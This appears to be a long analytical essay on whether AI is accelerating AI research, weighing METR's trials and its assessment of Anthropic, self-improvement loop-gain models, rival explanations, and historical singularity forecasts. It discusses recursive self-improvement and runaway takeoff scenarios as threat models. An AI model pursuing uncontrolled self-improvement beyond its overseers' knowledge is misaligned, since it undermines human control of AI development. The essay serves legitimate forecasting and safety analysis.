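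### Fast progress below the threshold

A self-improvement loop can still have a large effect when its gain is below 1. Each improvement speeds up research, which produces a further, smaller improvement. With a gain of 0.5, an initial improvement of 1 leads to further improvements of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 2. If staff, compute and other outside inputs keep growing at constant rates, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of capability by 1/(1 − gain).

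| Loop gain | Growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

For many practical purposes, the difference between a gain of 0.2 and a gain of 0.9 matters more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1. A tenfold speed-up that depends on a growing supply of chips would still transform the field, though people could slow it by restricting that supply.

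The table also allows a rough comparison with newer evidence. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a quotation in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Smith reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the loop was negligible before and AI has raised the growth rate to 1.8 times its earlier level, the gain is about 0.44. That would be well above Naam's range and slightly below Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

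This calculation assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. When AI suddenly becomes useful to researchers, progress can jump and then slow again as the easier discoveries run out, so a doubling over one year could come from a weaker loop. It could also be the start of a loop whose gain is above 1. Burtsev's model also implies that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. More money and researchers make AI improve faster without necessarily changing the loop gain, and a loop that has just passed the threshold can look like ordinary growth at first.

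Even above the threshold, the time needed to build the next model limits the loop's speed. In Burtsev's model, the extra growth from the loop cannot exceed ln(gain)/τ a year, where τ is the number of years before an improvement starts helping with research. With a gain of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers the company has. With a gain of 2 and the same delay, it could double every six months.

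A forecaster who adds a self-improvement loop to a trend also has to avoid counting AI's help twice. If that help has already contributed to the rise in the ECI since 2024, the measured 14 points a year include it, and multiplying that rate by 2.4 would count it again. The forecaster needs to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help, or how much the gain from that help has changed since the period in which the trend was measured.

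Measuring p directly would make both problems easier to solve. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much useful research each group completes. If the new model scored two ECI points higher, a difference of about 30% would put the company near Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

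## Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

The closest thing to a randomised comparison of research teams is a trial of programmers that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary by Joel Becker and colleagues, who conducted the trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

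Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The slowdown is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed, because the models are old, the sample is small, and people who know a project well have the least to gain from help. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more, because much of the later evidence on productivity is self-reported. Their tasks took 119% as long with AI as without it, but they believed the figure was 80%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, but if Anthropic's engineers made the same one when they reported being four times as productive, they were really about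 2.7 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues' loop gain, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, would then fall from 0.56 to 0.40.

By November METR (2025) was running a longer version of the trial, and in February METR (2026) reported on the new data. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the speedup, because many developers declined to take part, or withheld some of their tasks, to avoid working without AI. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve.

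### Agents on research tasks

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be overly critical of work on a question they have already answered themselves. Still, the agents fell short in the part of research that Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

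Ordinary programming has a similar gap between passing a test and satisfying an expert. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's records cover many more tasks. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Naam reads the same records as evidence of stagnation, because the agents are reliable only on short tasks.

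Both readings can be right, because an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 49 minutes | 1.07 times |
| 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 48 minutes | 3.75 times |

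Doubling the agent's success rate from 23% to 46% turns a negligible gain into a useful one, even though the agent is still far too unreliable to work unsupervised. But if checking its work takes an hour and a half, the agent makes the researcher slightly slower even at 46%. Slow checking could also explain why METR's developers lost time with tools that often worked.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to its R&D Automation Index, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that people still supervised that work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

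If AI took over 26% of the work and people spent no time on it, the work could go about 1.35 times as fast, because people could finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The true effect would be larger if AI also helped with the rest, and smaller if AI led many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and approaches full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend on the curve fitted to the endpoints, 1% and 26%. A straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points, the usual shape when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 50% in October 2026.

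### Code counts and opinions

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate how much this increased a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, Kwa found that output more than doubled under every model.

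A simplified calculation shows where a figure like that comes from. If 1% more code raises a researcher's output by a%, then eight times the code multiplies output by 8<sup>a</sup>. That is a factor of 1.5 when a is 0.2, 2 when a is 1/3, and 2.8 when a is 1/2. The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is as good as the rest. When code takes almost no effort to write, people will write more that is barely worth having, and counting lines doesn't distinguish it from useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

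METR (2026) surveyed technical workers on how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had in mind its earlier findings about misjudged productivity. In March 2025, METR was also running a trial that recorded a slowdown, though among different people.

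Anthropic has also relied on surveys of its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected, with good reason as it turned out, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

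By October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

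### METR inside Anthropic

Trials, task records and polls measure parts of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether a whole company has sped up. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

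METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some of the models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure near two.

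The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical noise in the scores. Overall, METR estimates that the speed-up on well-specified tasks is about twofold, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The project's staff also disagreed among themselves.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the result more surprising than it first looks, because compute growth normally accounts for much of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues use industry growth rates of fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. In natural logarithms these are 1.39 and 1.10, or about 2.48 together. Growth 1.9 times as fast would raise the total to about 4.72. Compute would still contribute only 1.39, so algorithms would have to contribute 3.33, three times as much as before. Algorithmic efficiency, including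 any gains from better data, would then be growing about 28-fold a year instead of threefold.

Anthropic's actual growth rates may differ, and the calculation assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. But it gives a rough idea of how much has to change in algorithms and data for the overall pace of progress to double. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up compute.

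It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On that guess, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. One reason for the guess is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff also told METR that AI had sped up work in their areas, mostly by assisting people rather than working autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher said that people now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work.

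METR looked for anything that might halt progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. Readers can compare the 1.9 figure with public test scores, but they cannot check the 80% figure. METR admits that this is far from ideal for such an important matter. It adds that even with the full data, its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence.

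METR also gives reasons why it might be exaggerating the speedup. The AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If a normal earlier rate would have been a quarter higher, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.5. But METR might instead be understating the speedup, because some of the growth rates it saw had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model changes in practice.

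### What Anthropic had said

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In its public risk report of August, it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. KSL reports that METR, which also reviewed a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Rodriguez, the private data gave a factor of 1.97, so "less than 2" was technically true.

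In September, Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in its system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release) for Claude Opus 5.5. It gave about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic had attached promises to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic crosses it if the company sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought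 the company had already met it. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic agreed it had in a later filing for its stock-market listing, and said it was still working out the implications.

In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. The report would be most useful if it included the reasons behind the 80%, though the company has been most careful to withhold those.

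Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how much AI speeds up its research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and that it has told investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise, so it benefits if the speedup looks large. But crossing the threshold brings expensive security commitments, which is a reason to play down the speedup until it is too obvious to deny.

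### Other explanations for the faster pace

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the test scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that once Ord allows for this jump, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The online commentator dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), also fitting a jump at Mythos, and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, explaining the scores requires both a jump and a moderate acceleration.

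| Estimate | How the scores are treated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Without the newest internal models | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR | With the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| dprkay | Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| Ord | Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.4 |

All the figures except Ord's lie inside METR's statistical interval, and his lies inside the wider range that METR would find unsurprising. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that was not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it gives people outside the company no better reason to believe the figure.

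Another objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain the speed-up. In a running thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and each company has sped up only once. If people attribute the first speed-up to reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist sees no reason to attribute the second to anything else. Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

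Epoch AI's findings fit this account. On three of its four measures of progress, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. METR also observed that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies, and that catching up could be the reason.

Rodriguez answers that a research breakthrough or a new source of data might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This reply fails against nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and it began when agents could do little useful research. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. However, nostalgebraist also finds the break in public data and disputes only its cause.

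OpenAI offers a better test, since it also has capable agents and uses them heavily. If agents drive the acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. Its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year for the best public models since late 2024. The two scales may not match exactly, but the increase is small at most and much less than a doubling. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year.

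Nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for the acceleration in late 2025 at least as well as AI assistance does. The timing also supports it. A model takes time to affect later models, so AI assistance could have caused a change in October 2025 largely through tools that researchers were using some months earlier, not long after METR's trial had found that tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. METR itself says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026, when the agents were far better. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI research assistance could have kept it going, but nobody can test that from the scores alone.

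Zvi largely accepts METR's conclusions and was mainly surprised that anyone found them surprising. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, says he was seriously mistaken. His change of mind carries some weight because he had made a numerical forecast.

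Patel compares much of AI research to mathematics, where AI can check its own answers. If he is right, AI's contribution should keep growing, regardless of what started the acceleration. The comparison is good in one respect, since a researcher can test a new training method by training a model and measuring its loss, without having to persuade a panel of experts.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker on the compute needed to test ideas. Checking a formal proof takes very little, whereas testing a training method takes much more, and a small test can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so an agent that practised only on small models would have badly underrated it. Mathematicians also often start with a problem that somebody else has stated. In Kirgis and colleagues' cases, the researchers rejected the agents' answers even though the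 questions had already been chosen, and choosing the questions is probably harder. Patel is probably right about training code and many other parts of AI development, where small experiments are a reliable guide, but it is unclear how much the other parts will slow progress.

### A doubled pace and a runaway one

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the acceleration would not necessarily be self-sustaining. METR observed one change of pace at a company whose compute supply was still growing, and a feedback loop with a gain below 1 can also produce such a change.

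In the runaway loop Rodriguez describes, the year Anthropic now needs to make what used to be two years' progress would shrink to six months, then three, then six weeks. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to two years, with infinite progress at the end, which is the hyperbolic growth of Yudkowsky's 1996 example. Cotra likewise says that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence follows within a year if the acceleration compounds. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and so far only the first interval has been observed. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen again may indicate a second, but the overall figures, 1.97 on Anthropic's private August data and 1.9 by METR's count in the autumn, show no rise.

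METR's numbers do allow a check on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, because a speed-up that has settled implies a particular loop gain.

| Measured speed-up | Loop gain if AI caused 80% of it | Loop gain if AI caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 times | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 1.9 times | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 3 times | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The gain calculated from METR's central figures falls between Naam's estimate and the calibration's. Naam's range looks about right if we use Ord's slope and assume a smaller role for AI. The gain could still be above 1, because the pace may not have stabilized.

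Another check, which does not depend on the pace having settled, uses the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They calculated that each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same, 29 points a year means that productivity would have to double roughly every two months. Even the Slack polls, which METR puts little trust in, show self-reported productivity doubling over "a few months". But the 15% comes from a period when algorithmic efficiency was growing threefold a year. If it is now growing several times faster and research effort has not kept up, each unit of effort is producing more and the loop needs less than 15% per point, which Anthropic has the figures to check.

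## How dated forecasts of both kinds have turned out

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The curve was hyperbolic, with a growth rate that rose as the population did, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. With N in billions and t as the year, their formula was:

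N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The table gives the formula's values for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
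| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

At first the population grew faster than the curve predicted, and Umpleby titled a 1987 article on the subject *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern says in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) that the calculations were more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. The population fell behind the curve from about 1993, and by 2020 the curve's prediction was more than three and a half times the actual population.

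Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to get attention. The failed forecast is therefore stronger evidence against the curve than against his judgement.

Von Foerster and his colleagues explained their curve by arguing that, because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population could grow faster than an ordinary exponential, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) explains. But this required extra productivity to lead to more people. The economist David Roodman writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep ultimately led to larger populations. In the last century or so, new ideas have kept making people more productive, but people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. World population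 growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The 1960 forecast gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The forecasters also calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. But the margin of error covered only the scatter of the data around a hyperbola, not the possibility that growth would stop being hyperbolic.

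UA.News describes the model as exponential, but an exponential would have been much more accurate. The formula gives a growth rate of about 1.5% a year for 1960. Holding that rate constant from a population of 3 billion would have given 7.3 billion for 2020, about 7% too low. That accuracy is partly luck, since the real growth rate rose well above 1.5% before it fell. Still, the same data and starting rate give 7.3 billion with an exponential curve and 28.6 billion with the formula's curve.

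The data also only loosely constrain the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) recounts that two earlier researchers tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as that date and could fit the population data with only small changes to the exponent. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100.

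Yakovenko's fit follows a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000, then departs from it. The hyperbola would reach infinity in 2030, but he predicts that world population will peak that year at 8.23 billion. The population may already have exceeded that figure. It was 8.06 billion in 2023, and growth of even 0.8% a year since then would have taken it past 8.23 billion in 2026.

### A hyperbola for the world economy

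If ideas now make people richer instead of more numerous, total output may be a better quantity to fit than population. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and puts the exponent b in the growth rule kN<sup>1+b</sup> at 0.55. In this model, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46.

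In his example, the world doubles its workers, factories and skills in a generation. That alone would double output, but the world also doubles its technology, which makes each of those inputs twice as productive, so output quadruples. The world can then invest four times as much. In the next generation it triples every input, including technology, and output rises ninefold. Technology causes the acceleration because everyone can use an idea at once, whereas only one factory can use a particular machine.

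Roodman added random shocks to the model, so that a plague or a war could delay growth for a long time, and simulated thousands of possible histories. He hoped to find that infinite output was possible but not inevitable. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that it would never become infinite was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

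That last figure is not credible, and he does not believe it himself. Like von Foerster's range, it assumes that the type of curve is right. Infinite output is impossible, so the model is certain to fail before then. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

The curve already fits recent growth poorly. In a hyperbola with b equal to 0.55, the growth rate is 1/(0.55 × the years left until infinity). If infinity falls in 2047, the rate should have been 6.5% in 2019 and should be nearly 9% in 2026. The world economy grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in size, and has grown more slowly since. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than the model predicted from earlier history. Growth in the nineteenth century had been faster than predicted, so the curve smooths over both the Industrial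 Revolution and the recent slowdown.

One participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that slow periods tend to persist, and that a model allowing for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087 or later. The same person thinks population growth may have driven the historical acceleration, in which case the acceleration may not return. Roodman suggests that AI could make up for the missing population growth, but supporting that claim requires evidence about AI rather than historical output figures.

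### Looking for acceleration in economic data

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what should be happening besides rising output if computers were about to make economic growth explode, by which he meant growth above 20% a year. He did not extrapolate total output itself.

His answer depends on how easily companies can substitute computers and software for other inputs. In a typical simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. This means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant. With an elasticity below 1, labour would limit growth.

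Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them mainly to American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | No |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, but slowly |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No |

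He extended the two positive trends and found that they would take about a century or more to reach the levels associated with explosive growth, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. This is also a trend forecast, and it can mislead if growth accelerates. In his simulation, growth stays fairly ordinary for decades and becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Extending a straight line from the early part of such a path would put the explosion much too late.

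His conclusion has held up so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses five indicators to measure three of his tests and adds seven of its own. In its update of 1 July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of an economic transformation and two gave strong evidence. Growth in output, labour productivity and overall productivity was neutral, and the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

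The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound because both measures have only continued their long upward trends. The lab compares recent values with the level of each trend in 2010 and does not extend the trend to the present, so a measure that keeps rising as it did before can count as strong evidence.

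These indicators also respond slowly. If AI doubled the pace of research at one company, as METR thinks happened at Anthropic, American productivity would hardly change until customers used the results. Neutral figures in July 2026 are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about whether a laboratory was close to building something that would.

### Curves with a ceiling

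Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, has been criticising Kurzweil's curves for twenty years. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis reveals that all fifteen lists of milestones behind Kurzweil's main chart came from Modis's own articles. He had never claimed that the lists were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he added them. The fifteenth was the average of thirteen of the others.

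He also objects that Kurzweil judged his fits by R², a measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together. A nearly flat straight line and a steep one have a perfect R² of 1, even though they fit each other very poorly.

His main argument is that nothing grows exponentially for ever. He expects growth to follow an S-curve, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much is left. With a ceiling of M, a midpoint at t₀ and a steepness of a, the curve is:

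X = M / (1 + e<sup>−a(t − t₀)</sup>)

Logistic growth is at first almost the same as exponential growth. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that when logistic growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. If a forecaster notices the difference at that point, there is still about sevenfold growth to come.

He is right that physical growth must end, but knowing that a ceiling exists does not help much without knowing where it is. His own S-curves show how hard that is to judge:

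| Forecast by Modis in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Internet use outside the US and the EU would level off at 33% within ten years | About two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024 |
| The number of transistors on a chip would rise less than eightfold | It rose from about 3 billion to 114 billion by 2022 |
| US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | Growth has stayed at a little over 2% a year on average |

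He did expect internet use in Africa, China and India to rise much further eventually, once infrastructure improved, but he still fitted ceilings to two technologies that had a great deal of growth left.

Modis claims more success with milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none occurred. His S-curve puts the next one in about 2033. But the smartphone, AlphaGo and the Transformer all appeared within about a year of the three earlier dates, and could easily be counted as milestones. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a milestone, Kurzweil's supporters and Modis can both claim to be right.

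Forecasters can project infinite growth, steady growth or a plateau from much the same data, depending on the curve they choose. Von Foerster and Roodman both got a singularity simply because they chose a hyperbola, without assuming anything about superhuman machines. A date from such a curve is therefore not independent support for Good's argument, even if it is close to Kurzweil's 2045.

### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

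The best-known singularity forecasts did not come from fitted hyperbolas, and several have now come due.

| Forecast | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, as a guess | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Good: the same, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open |
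| Kurzweil: brain-scale hardware for $1,000 | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, but it is hard to say how wrong because he gave no exact probability. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Good would score 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

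Vinge's window for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, though few people at the time would have disagreed. Arrival in 2029 or even 2032 would be a respectable result for a forecast made in 1993. People will remember the forecast as a triumph if the year is 2029, and will probably call it a near miss if it is 2032.

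Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2020. A good graphics card that year cost about $700 and performed about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second, so his forecast was more than 200 times too high. The gap is smaller if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI systems can use. If performance doubled every year, the rate he described in 2001, a factor of 200 would be a delay of nearly eight years.

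In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor each bet $10,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. Their rules require long interviews by several judges. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 has therefore passed an easier version of the test, but the bet is still open.

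The software has come mostly from training networks on huge amounts of text, rather than from reverse-engineering the brain as Kurzweil expected, so his 2029 forecast may prove right for partly the wrong reason. That would be good evidence for forecasting from computing power, but it would lend little support to his account of how that power would become intelligence.

His economic forecasts look worse. He wrote that by 2040 enormous growth in wealth would make America's debts look small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that more than half the time between his book and 2040 has passed, and asks whether any of this feels true. The forecast could still come true, but the growth would have to come very quickly in the years that remain.

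### AI 2027 and its curve

*AI 2027*, which Marcus accuses of persuading through storytelling, has an appendix containing a model that people can check. The model forecasts a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for that job. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

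In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, from different starting points.

| Starting horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
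|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28 | 42 |
| 1 minute | 34 | 60 |
| 1 second | 39 | 86 |

An AI that can initially do only one-second tasks would reach the target just eleven months after one that starts with fifteen-minute tasks. As with von Foerster's forecast, the answer depends far more on the choice of curve than on the measurements.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the trend to accelerate because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no 50% horizon. For AI to reach that level, the measured horizon must at some point rise without limit. This justifies expecting some acceleration eventually, but it does not show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right amount.

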